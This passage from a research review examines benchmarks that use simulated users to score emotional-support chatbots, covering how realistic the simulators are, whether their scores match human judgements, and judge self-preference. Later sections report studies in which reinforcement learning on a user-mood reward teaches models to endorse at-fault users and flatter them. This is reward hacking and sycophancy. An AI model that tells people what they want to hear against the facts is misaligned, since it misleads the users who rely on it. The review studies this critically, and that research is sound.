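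Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the tested model alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. People misunderstand instructions and leave things out, and the tested model has to cope with that less often when the customers are simulated. A real Maya might forget to mention the meeting at nine, or answer a question the model hadn't asked.

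### Likeness in wording and conduct

Comparisons with logs of real conversations go beyond customer service. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 conversations between people and chatbots in 16 areas, including 62 conversations about mental health. They summarised what each person was trying to do and gave the task to seven simulated users. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o mini wrote 418 when told only that it was a human user, and GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a persona written for the scenario.

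The simulated users also tended to praise the chatbot more than real users did, express more joy, and say more about their relationships, past and plans. Detailed personas made this excess disclosure worse. On a measure where 0 means the same pattern of personal disclosures as real users, GPT-5.2 went from 58.0 with the generic persona to 91.5 with the detailed one. A model given a long persona seems to use as much of it as possible, which is a risk for any test that gives Maya a page of background. But some of the extra praise may have been deserved, because the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o mini, while the real ones had talked to other chatbots.

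Simulated users also plan differently from people. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people and a set of simulated users plan trips, meals, gifts and ways to learn a skill. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

One likely cause is that companies train these models to be assistants, whose answers should be complete and clear. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to write the user's messages instead, using what people had typed in about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The larger model, UserLM-8B, wrote opening messages that were about as varied in wording as those of real people. It scored 94.6% on a measure of this variety, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o.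 The researchers also found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users. As an assistant on coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8B did.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But a simulated user can also make the tested model fail by playing its part badly, so a harder simulator is not necessarily more realistic. In τ-bench, UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and it put nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers into each message as people did. Zhou and colleagues think UserLM-8B lowered success because it follows complicated instructions poorly.

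UserLM-8B resembled real users most closely overall in Liu and colleagues' comparison, though some of the conversations compared came from the same collection as its training data. It was weaker at matching users' emotions. For example, real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, but UserLM-8B did not reproduce this difference. Across the 16 areas, the frequency of its emotions had an average correlation of 0.47 with that of real users, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with detailed personas. The simulator that writes most like a person may therefore be the wrong choice for a test like SAGE.

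*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the user in 795 real conversations and kept the assistant close to the original conversation, so that real and simulated users faced the same situation. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and itself the most human-like of the general-purpose models, but on the User-Sim Index Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 62.0, well below GPT-4o. Scores also depended on which model was the judge. When GPT-4o simulated the user, its score for resemblance to the real person ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and the highest came from GPT-4o as the judge. The resemblance scores Claude Sonnet 4 gave as a judge correlated fairly well with those of human annotators (0.61 to 0.70).

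Another of their experiments measured both how human a simulated user seems and how closely it resembles a particular person. On a set of conversations in which people clarify what they are searching for, Claude Sonnet 4 played the user, given either a full description of the person's aims and manner or only a topic of a few words. The judge was asked to pick the real person from two transcripts. Counting ties as half, it picked the simulated user 62% of the time with the full description and 84% with only the topic. Yet the simulated user resembled the actual person slightly less when given only the topic. Similarly, fluent small talk could make Maya convincing even if she no longer had the goals on her card.

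### Simulated patients with depression

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations much closer to Maya's. Seven language models played patients with depression, using two existing methods for simulating patients, and talked to a model that played the counsellor. The researchers compared the simulated patients with the patients in an earlier collection of conversations about depression.

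The simulated patients wrote longer messages than the human patients and improved faster. The human patients averaged 18 words per message, while the simulated ones averaged 64 to 319, depending on the model and method. At every turn up to the 16th, more than 40% of the human patients were still going over the same problem. Most simulated patients had moved on to reflecting on their problem or seeing it in a new way by about the third turn, and positive messages were increasing by the fourth. At any given turn, 30% to 50% of the human patients' messages were emotionally neutral, but almost none of the simulated patients' messages were neutral after the first turn.

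Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated conversations and chose the patient who communicated more like a real one. Their majority choice agreed with PSI-Bench's ranking 92% of the time, though every pair was at least four places apart in that ranking. The professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished, too self-aware and too quick to suggest solutions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, produced the most realistic patient, and gpt-oss-120b finished last. But the human patients in the collection were actors or crowdworkers, so the benchmark measures how closely the simulators resemble people talking about depression in these settings rather than patients in a clinic.

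A simulated patient who recovers by the fourth turn whatever the counsellor says would make every counsellor look good. SAGE's users clearly aren't like that, since they often left conversations with the weaker models. Their reaction rules specify what they dislike, and may even make them harsher than people, who can find a reply unhelpful and carry on. Whether a simulated user is too easy or too hard to please probably depends on its instructions, so subtracting τ-bench's 14 points from an emotional support score would be a mistake.

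The habits of style are more likely to carry over. Simulated users wrote too much in most of these comparisons, from customer service to depression, although Seshadri and colleagues found that their messages were similar in length to real users' messages. Early disclosure probably carries over too, unless something like CompanionBench's gate prevents it. Even with that gate, raters could often tell the simulator from real users. The results on dialect raise the question of whether a simulated user reacts to sympathy more like people from one background than others, which remains open in the emotional tests.

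Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversation, and recommend a separate comparison for each setting. For emotional support, researchers could interview each person, then have them talk to several models about a problem of their own. The researchers would write a card for each person from the interview and have a simulated version of that person talk to the same models. Interviewing people after the conversations would be less suitable, because what the models said might change how they describe their wishes.

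### Whether a correct ranking is enough

A simulator could fail all these comparisons and still be useful. If Maya is twice as polite as a real nurse to every model, the scores may be too high, but the models can still be ranked correctly, and someone choosing between them may need only the ranking. This is roughly what happened when GPT-5.1 played CompanionBench's users.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, tested this argument with people. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from nine language models with a mathematics problem or a document, and rated the help. GPT-4o then played each person in a conversation with the same model, and another version of GPT-4o rated the results. The table compares a basic simulated user, one with a limit on message length, and the best version with a profile taken from the real conversation. The last two columns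 give rank correlations with people's ratings. The first of these columns treats each model at each difficulty level, or with each type of document, as a separate case, which makes 27 cases.

| Task and simulated user | Words per message | 27 cases | Nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: basic | 89.5 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics: length limit | 21.4 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics: best profile | 23.5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
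| Documents: basic | 123.9 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Documents: length limit | 30.5 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Documents: best profile | 58.2 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Real people wrote 15.5 words per message about mathematics and 32.6 about documents. Dou and colleagues emphasise the 27 cases, where profiles clearly improved on the basic simulated user. For documents, though, a simple length limit did just as well as the full profile. The profiles may also have had an unfair advantage, because they describe things like the person's confidence and emotions during a conversation with a particular model, which may partly reveal how well that model did.

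The ranking of the nine models is more relevant to a leaderboard. In mathematics, the basic simulated user ranked them almost exactly as people did, although it wrote nearly six times as much per message. This is good support for the argument that a simulator doesn't have to be lifelike. For documents, no version of the simulated user got above 0.47, and with only nine models even that could be chance. People had rated seven of the nine between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so most of the models barely differed. Simulated users can apparently tell apart models that differ a lot, but these results don't show that they can do so when people find the models about equally good. Emotional support may be closer to that situation, because participants in Gong and colleagues' experiment agreed so little on which replies were best.

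A high rank correlation can also come from one obvious pattern. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used language models to repeat an earlier study in which 50 people saw the start of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The questions came from five subjects, and the answers began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty, which gave 15 rates of reliance, one for each combination. The largest simulator, Qwen 72B, put these rates in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.87, but missed them by 30.9 percentage points on average. A rule that used only the average human rate for each level of certainty had a higher correlation, 0.94, so Qwen had mostly reproduced people's tendency to rely more on confident answers.

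The subtler differences between subjects were harder to reproduce. Mistral Small, the most accurate simulator in that part of the study, missed them by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give about 3.5. A simulator that gets a large effect right can therefore be less accurate on small ones than assuming no difference. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. They also did not have the original study's individual answers.

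The argument from rankings also requires the simulator's errors to affect all models in much the same way. Suppose a real Maya would not reveal that she only wants somebody to listen, but the simulated Maya says so in her second message. A model that never asks questions will then do as well as one that would have worked out what she wanted, even though the two would have scored very differently with the real Maya.

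## Checking whether the scores match people's judgements

A simulated Maya could write exactly like a tired nurse and still score replies in a way that no nurse would. To check for this, researchers have to compare her scores with people's judgements. SAGE's best-known validation results don't make this comparison, even though they involve a questionnaire that psychologists developed for people.

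### SAGE's two correlations

The Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory measures the quality of a relationship, typically between a counsellor and a client. It has four scales. Empathic understanding is how well the counsellor grasps what the client feels, including feelings the client expresses only indirectly. Level of regard is how much respect and affection the counsellor shows. Congruence is the counsellor's honesty and sincerity, and unconditionality is whether the counsellor's regard stays the same when the client's feelings or behaviour change. In counselling research, clients usually fill in the inventory themselves.

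Zhang and colleagues used a version with 12 statements. They took conversations between ten tested models and simulated users played by DeepSeek-V3. They then gave the users' private thoughts back to DeepSeek-V3 and had it rate how well the thoughts fitted each statement. They did this three times and averaged the results. The ratings had a correlation of 0.818 with the emotion score.

The same model wrote the thoughts, chose the score and completed the questionnaire. If DeepSeek-V3 writes that Maya feels brushed off, it will probably lower her score and later mark the helper down for understanding. The score and the questionnaire rating would agree just as well even if a real nurse would have been grateful for the plan. The check is still worth running, because a low correlation would have meant that the scores had little to do with the thoughts. But it shows only that DeepSeek-V3's outputs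 are consistent with each other, not that they match people's judgements.

The other correlation, 0.788, is between the emotion score and ratings of the conversation itself for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection. Gemini 2.5 Pro formulated these criteria, and DeepSeek-V3 again gave the ratings. This comparison is slightly more independent because the judge rates the conversation, not the private thoughts. However, the conversation includes the user's messages, which SAGE prompts the user to write differently depending on the score. If Maya writes "thank you, I needed that", the judge can infer that her score is high without assessing the reply that pleased her. Researchers could avoid this problem by having the judge rate each reply before it sees the user's reaction.

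Because the judge is a language model, its inner states and scores may not reflect what a person would experience. Parks and colleagues call this the "simulator gap". Their objection is right, but they also credit SAGE with calibrating its scores against human relationship scales. The scale is human only in that psychologists wrote it for people. The 2026 conference version of SAGE is easy to misread in the same way, because its abstract still presents the two correlations as "validating psychological fidelity".

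### What the human annotators checked

A later version of SAGE adds a comparison with people's judgements. The four annotators who judged whether the simulated user's private thoughts were reasonable also said whether the user's emotion score should go up or down, given the same information as the simulated user. SAGE's prediction matched an individual annotator's answer 85.3% of the time on average, and the majority answer 90.0% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 78.5% of the time.

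This is much better evidence than the correlations, and it suggests that DeepSeek-V3 reads a card and a reply roughly as people do. But the card includes the reaction rules, so an annotator who reads that plans lower Maya's score will say that the plan lowers it. The annotators were checking whether the model had applied the rules sensibly. They couldn't show that the rules describe how any real person reacts, because Maya is invented.

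The question also covered only the direction of the change, so a drop of 1 and a drop of 10 count as the same answer, although the second moves the user much closer to leaving. The 85.3% is less impressive if most of the changes went the same way, because someone who always gave the more common answer would also do well.

Small disagreements also add up over a conversation. If errors are independent, a simulated user will agree with an annotator about all of eight replies only 28% of the time (0.853⁸). Averaging 100 conversations will cancel out many of these errors, provided the errors don't consistently favour one kind of reply, but the score for a single conversation is much less reliable.

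### Replacing the simulated user

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with other models as the simulated user. They compared how four simulators ranked the same ten tested models:

| Simulated user | Average score of the tested models | Rank correlation with DeepSeek-V3's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.3 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5, thinking | 63.9 | 0.94 |

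According to the appendix, every pair of simulators had a rank correlation above 0.91, but the paper's table shows a correlation of 0.84 between the rankings from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.85 between those from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 without thinking. If one of ten models moves four places and the four it passes each shift by one, the new ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with the old one. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.84 therefore differ noticeably, even if the best and worst models stay well apart.

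Changing which model played the user raised the average score by as much as 18.3 points, which is more than the gap between first and seventh place on SAGE's published leaderboard. A score of 60 therefore means little unless we know which model played the user. The differences between tested models also change in size. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 6.5 points with DeepSeek-V3 as the user, but by only 2.8 with Gemini 2.5.

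The simulators also appear to favour different kinds of support. In spot checks, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance, such as a promise that everything will be fine, while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to generic comfort that didn't analyse the causes of the problem. Maya's card is supposed to determine whether she wants an analysis. If the model playing her favours one kind of support regardless of the card, that bias will affect the scores from users with very different cards.

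Stable rankings are good evidence that a result doesn't depend on one simulator's quirks, but weaker evidence that people would produce the same ranking, because the simulators may share biases. Companies train language models on similar text and reward similar kinds of answer. If all four simulators overrate replies that paraphrase, validate and then advise, their scores will agree but be wrong. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states in its subtitle that consensus between models is not alignment with people.

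### People who rated their own conversations

EmoHarbor tests this more directly, because Ye and colleagues asked people to rate conversations they had taken part in themselves. They chose 50 participants from more than 600 who completed a questionnaire. All 50 had used language models before, had a definite personal problem to discuss and were psychologically stable. The participants read sample conversations and rating guidelines, then talked to five models in random order without knowing which was which. Each conversation lasted at least ten turns, and afterwards the participant rated it on EmoHarbor's ten scales. After the researchers interviewed the participants and removed those who hadn't taken the task seriously, 183 of a possible 250 conversations remained.

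Four judge models then rated the same conversations. Each judge saw the conversation alone, then the conversation with the participant's profile, and finally both of these with the participant's private states. These are the correlations with the participants' own ratings of whether the conversation had helped to resolve their problem:

| Judge | Conversation only | With profile | With profile and private states |
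|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The participants never reported these private states. EmoHarbor's thinker, the agent that writes a simulated user's thoughts, guessed them from the conversation up to each point, so the judge received no new facts about the participants. The guesses probably helped because they made the judge consider each reply from the participant's side before giving a rating, much as step-by-step reasoning helps with other tasks. The improvement doesn't show that the guesses match what the participants were thinking. Researchers could test that by stopping some participants after a reply, asking what went through their minds, and comparing their answers with the thinker's guesses.

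The extra information didn't always bring the scores closer to people's judgements. Kimi-K2's correlation with people on safety fell from 0.54 to 0.46 as it received more information, and GPT-4's on empathy fell from 0.35 to 0.33. Averaged over all ten scales, though, Qwen3-235B's correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.43 and then to 0.48.

A correlation of 0.57 means that the judge's ratings account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings (0.57² ≈ 0.32). If the 183 conversations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.66, but each participant rated several conversations, so the true interval is wider. Ye and colleagues call this level of agreement usable, which seems fair for averages over many conversations, but it is too low to tell whether a particular person felt helped.

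Some of the disagreement may not matter for a leaderboard. One participant may give every model a 5 while another never goes above 3, and a judge that can't predict this could still rank the five models correctly. A judge could also predict which participants rate generously but not which model they liked most. Comparing each participant's ratings of the five models with the judge's ratings of the same five conversations would distinguish these cases.

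The study also tests only part of EmoHarbor. Because the participants wrote their own messages, it checks the evaluator, with some input from the thinker, but not the simulated conversations that produce the benchmark's scores. Ye and colleagues' other statistics don't provide the missing check. They report that "users can reliably differentiate" between the models, but those users are simulated. Their measure of how far users agree, 0.427, isn't separate evidence because it is their measure of how far apart the models are, 0.745, divided by 1.745.

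### Where judges tend to agree with people

SOTOPIA's 2023 results suggest which kinds of rating we can trust. Zhou and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 200 of its conversations and compared their average ratings with those of GPT-4. The table shows the correlations separately for characters played by models and by people:

| Dimension | Played by models | Played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
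| Finances | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| New knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | not reported |

GPT-4 did best at judging whether a character had achieved its goal, which is often something concrete, such as a price. It did worse at judging whether the character was believable or had learned anything. When GPT-4 and people disagreed, GPT-4 usually gave the higher score. Four of the six correlations between GPT-4's scores and people's scores were also lower when people played the characters, so a judge that works fairly well on conversations between models may be less accurate on conversations that include people.

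GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge, but newer work on empathy found a similar pattern. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared language models with experts and crowdworkers, using several rating schemes and sets of conversations. The models were generally reliable where the experts agreed, and much more reliable than the crowdworkers. The experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities.

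A judge model can therefore probably detect whether a reply includes a question for Maya or acknowledges what she said. It is harder to judge whether she felt understood, and experts may not be the right people to do so. If three counsellors admire a reply but Maya finds it patronising, a test meant to measure how users feel should use Maya's judgement.

### Models that favour their own family

Even a judge that agrees with people on average may be too generous to certain models. The most obvious risk is self-preference, where a judge favours its own output or that of models from the same company. A simple comparison of scores can't detect this, because the model the judge rates highly may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of judge models, reviews earlier work in which confusing bias with quality distorted the results.

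One solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own answers to medical questions with the rank outside judges gave the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges seem to favour their own way of answering even when the answers are unlabelled. Making transcripts anonymous therefore does little to prevent the bias.

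*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in every model it tested, though GPT-4o's was fairly small and the judges worked with images as well as text. Nine of the 12 comparisons between different Qwen models showed a preference for the other Qwen model's outputs.

Other studies found much less favouritism towards a judge's family:

- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges preferred feedback from smaller models in their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more than the other judges did. The Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its relative.
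- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* also used human ratings to remove real differences in quality, and found family effects of at most 0.035 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from chance.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, found no strong family pattern among its three judges. Its weighted panel had a kappa of 0.55 with human annotators, compared with 0.50 when all the judges counted equally.

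Self-preference therefore looks common, while preference for the rest of the family varies with the judge and the task. None of these studies had the judge play the user, where a bias could also affect how the conversation develops. SAGE's published scores allow a rough check by the same method, because two of the simulators and two of the tested models are versions of Gemini 2.5:

| Tested model | DeepSeek-V3 as user | Gemini 2.5 as user | Rise |
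|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 53.0 | 83 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5, thinking | 65.9 | 88 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.8 | 71.5 | 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 61.3 | 74.3 | 13 |

Gemini 2.5 without thinking scored 1.8 points less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with DeepSeek-V3 as the user, but 11.5 points more with Gemini 2.5 as the user. We would expect this if Gemini scored its own replies too highly, although DeepSeek-V3 might instead be scoring them too low. Chance could also account for much of the 13-point shift. If the conversations are independent and scores vary by about 30 points between users, the margin of error on the shift is around 12 points. Still, these two simulators had a rank correlation of 0.92, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a large change in one model's score.

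### A validation study with real users

Researchers could also check the scores directly by having people and simulated copies of them talk to the same models. Suppose 100 people and their copies each talk to five models. The people should be the main raters, because only they know how the replies felt. At the end of each conversation, they could give a number from 0 to 100, with the same wording as SAGE's emotion score, and fill in the short Barrett-Lennard questionnaire themselves. Half of them could also give a number after every reply. Comparing the two halves' final ratings would show whether these interruptions change them.

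Three counsellors could then rate a sample of the transcripts without seeing the people's ratings. If the counsellors predict those ratings no better than the simulated users do, the simulated users are doing about as well as an informed outsider can.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference between models that matters. If final ratings have a standard deviation of about 30 points, as SAGE's do, and each person's ratings of two models have a correlation of 0.5, then 100 people give a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference between the models. Reducing it to 3 points would take 400 people. Ye and colleagues lost 27% of their conversations, so it would be sensible to recruit about 140 people to finish with 100.

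People won't agree perfectly with each other. SOTOPIA's crowdworkers had a kappa of about 0.5, and in Gong and colleagues' study 100 people hardly agreed about which replies were best. The same person's ratings can also vary, which researchers could measure by asking participants to reread their conversations a few days later and rate them again. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.6, even a judge whose scores matched everybody's underlying opinion perfectly could only reach a correlation of about 0.77 (√0.6) with a single set. A judge's correlation of 0.57 therefore looks better when compared with that limit than with 1.

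It would also help to decide in advance which results would count against the score:

| Result | What should follow |
|---|---|
| People clearly prefer one model and the simulated users clearly prefer another | Don't use the test to choose between models |
| The order is right, but all the scores are too high by a similar amount | Publish the ranking, and don't interpret the scores as people's feelings |
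| The score predicts people's ratings no better than the length of the replies does | Reject the score |
| The score works overall but fails for people who want practical help | Leave those users out of the average until their cards or rules are fixed |
| A simulator raises its own family's scores by more than the gap between leading models | Use simulators from several other families |

"Clearly" should mean that the difference is larger than its margin of error. If people rate all five models within 6 points of each other, the study can't confirm any ranking of them, and researchers should add a much weaker and a much stronger model. Adding these models would make a high correlation easier to get, so researchers should report the close pairs separately.

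Researchers should also set aside a few of the people's problems and at least one tested model while they work on the prompts. Otherwise they could adjust the reaction rules until the scores matched these 100 people's judgements, and learn very little about whether the scores would match other people's.

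## Checking whether the test rewards understanding or agreement

Even if a simulated Maya scored replies exactly as a real nurse would, a high score might only show that a model agreed with her. Suppose she shouted at Dana in front of a patient after the eleventh extra shift, and wants to hear that she did nothing wrong. One model tells her that Dana deserved it, and her score rises by 8. Another recognizes what she wants to hear, but tells her that she was worn out and that shouting was still unfair to Dana, and her score drops by 5. The second model may have understood her better, but SAGE would rank it lower because the score depends on how Maya feels, not on whether she was wrong.

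Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them against the facts or their own interests. Because of it, scores on these tests may not measure what researchers say they measure. If automatic agreement added 40 points to the final score of each of SAGE's 11 users who want to hear that they aren't at fault, a model's average would rise by 4.4 points, which is more than the gap between fourth and eighth place on SAGE's leaderboard. Automatic agreement could also lower its scores with users who want a frank analysis, so the net effect depends on the mix of users.

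### Training a model on the emotion score

The mix matters even more when developers use the score to train a model. RLVER, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2025, does this with reinforcement learning. The model talks to 500 simulated users built by SAGE's method, and each conversation earns a reward

r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score after the last turn. A conversation that leaves Maya at 72 earns 0.72. Training then makes the kinds of reply that led to high rewards more likely. The model's instructions tell it to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, and don't mention honesty.

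Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply. These are the results on SAGE's test:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
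| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version scored within a point of GPT-4o-Latest, which had led SAGE's leaderboard with 79.9. Training lowered the version's score on a mathematics test only from 77.8 to 76.6, and slightly raised its score on a coding test. But DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. In simulated small talk, which wasn't part of the training, the same version scored 62.1, compared with 80.9 for GPT-4o-Latest.

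A model trained on a score may learn to raise it without doing what the score is meant to reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang and colleagues argue that their varied users reduce this risk, and they show that the higher scores didn't simply come from longer replies. But the model could also have raised its score by agreeing with users more. Praise and "deep empathy" both became much more common during training, and their definition of deep empathy includes sharing an experience in order to agree with the user's view, so a model that agreed more would have been counted as more empathetic.

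In an outside audit, *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested RLVER models and untrained ones in 480 conversations with difficult simulated users, who might distort events, escalate, or press for unconditional validation. The PPO version with reasoning finished with an average score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size, and detected hidden intentions 47% more often. But the two didn't differ reliably on a separate measure of how well a model tracks the user's emotional state. S K and colleagues caution that this result applies to their family of simulators and reveals little about what goes on inside the model. It does show that a model can get much better at improving a simulated user's mood without getting measurably better at tracking it.

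### Changing how many users want approval

In RLVER's training set, 24.6% of the users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. A model could please them by working out who they are and endorsing only them, or by becoming more willing to endorse everyone. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, a November 2026 paper from Tsinghua University, tested which of these happens by changing only the share of such users.

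The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and the emotion score, while a Qwen3.6 model played the users. Approval-seekers made up 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of the users. The researchers did ten training runs, three for each share except 12%, which had one.

They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so a warm reply that also pointed out a mistake didn't count. Two judge models from different families labelled the replies. Two people also labelled 150 of them, and where both people gave the same label, the judge models matched it at least 96% of the time.

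Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without any approval-seekers left that figure at 34–36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of approval-seekers raised it by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other. But the runs varied a lot. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, two runs with 50% approval-seekers raised endorsement by 10.6 and 20.9 points.

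Adding requests for honesty to the posts, such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", did not measurably limit the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters. Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% approval-seekers, endorsement rose by 11.1 points with such a request and 12.7 without one. The requests prevented an estimated 13% of the increase, but the margin of error includes zero. They also had little effect on the untrained model, lowering endorsement by no more than 4 points.

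Replacing the user's emotion score with an outside judge's rating reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The researchers repeated the training with a reward from a model that read the conversation without seeing the user's profile or emotion score. Its instructions didn't mention agreement. Raising the share of approval-seekers from zero to 50% still increased endorsement by 13.1 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion score. The judge could see how the users reacted, so it probably picked up their wish for approval, and outside judges in other tests could do the same.

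### Discrimination and criterion

If a model endorses at-fault posters more often than before, it may have become worse at telling who is at fault, or it may tell this as well as before but endorse people more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations.

In this case, a hit is an endorsement of somebody who isn't at fault, and a false alarm is an endorsement of somebody who is. The theory treats each post as having some strength of evidence that the poster is blameless. This evidence follows one bell curve for blameless posters and another, lower on the scale, for at-fault posters. The model endorses a poster when the evidence passes a certain bar. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the bar relative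 to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means readier endorsement. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative.

The untrained model endorsed 61% of the blameless posters and 34% of the at-fault ones. Since z(0.61) is about 0.28 and z(0.34) about −0.41,

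d′ ≈ 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69

c ≈ −½ × (0.28 − 0.41) ≈ 0.07

According to the Qwen3.6 judge, adding 50 percentage points of approval-seekers lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Applying those changes to the untrained model gives c ≈ −0.39 and d′ ≈ 0.81. Running the formulas backwards turns these into rates again:

z(H) = d′/2 − c ≈ 0.80, so H ≈ 0.79

z(F) = −d′/2 − c ≈ −0.02, so F ≈ 0.49

The model would now endorse 79% of the blameless posters and 49% of the at-fault ones. Both rates rose because the threshold for endorsement dropped. If only the at-fault rate had risen to 49%, while the blameless rate stayed at 61%, d′ would have dropped to about 0.3, and we would conclude that the model had lost much of its ability to tell the groups apart.

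An ordinary accuracy score would not show this change. Suppose we count a reply as correct if it endorses a blameless poster or doesn't endorse an at-fault one. The untrained model gets 635 of the 1,000 posts right, and the trained one about 650. Yet the trained model tells about 75 more at-fault posters that they did nothing wrong.

The researchers conclude that a remedy should adjust the bar because discrimination is intact, but discrimination was poor to begin with. A d′ of 0.69 means the two curves overlap heavily, so wherever the bar is set, the model will either endorse many people who are at fault or withhold endorsement from many who aren't. A good adviser needs better discrimination as well as a suitable bar.

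### When the model knows what the user wants

When a model can't tell which users want approval, endorsing everyone can raise its average score even if most users don't want approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that endorsing an approval-seeker adds 20 points to the final score and endorsing anybody else subtracts 5. If a quarter of users are approval-seekers, endorsing everyone gains 20 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.75 = 1.25 points per user. If only a tenth are, it loses 2.5. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, likewise link a model's drift towards agreement to a gap in average reward.

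They also discuss using a reward without further training, by generating several candidate replies and keeping the one with the highest reward. Generating more candidates increases the pressure toward replies that the reward favors. A company that tried 20 versions of a model and released the one with the highest SAGE score would be applying a mild form of the same pressure, so a test can encourage agreement even if nobody trains on it.

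The Tsinghua researchers found that it was hard to tell from the opening message what a simulated user wanted. The models also rarely challenged users during training, so they had few chances to learn that some users would have liked it. Among users who wanted reflection or analysis, endorsement rose from 71% to 92% during training.

In another experiment, the model was told each user's goal during training, in its instructions or by the user. After training, it endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the untrained model did, by 5 to 31 points according to one judge. Its endorsements still didn't match whether posters were at fault any better than before training.

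Better inference therefore won't solve the problem by itself. A model that worked out every hidden intention in SAGE and acted on it would tell the version of Maya who wants to be cleared of blame that shouting was fine. It would get a high score, and the score would reflect real social understanding, even though what the model told her was false.

### How far the result carries

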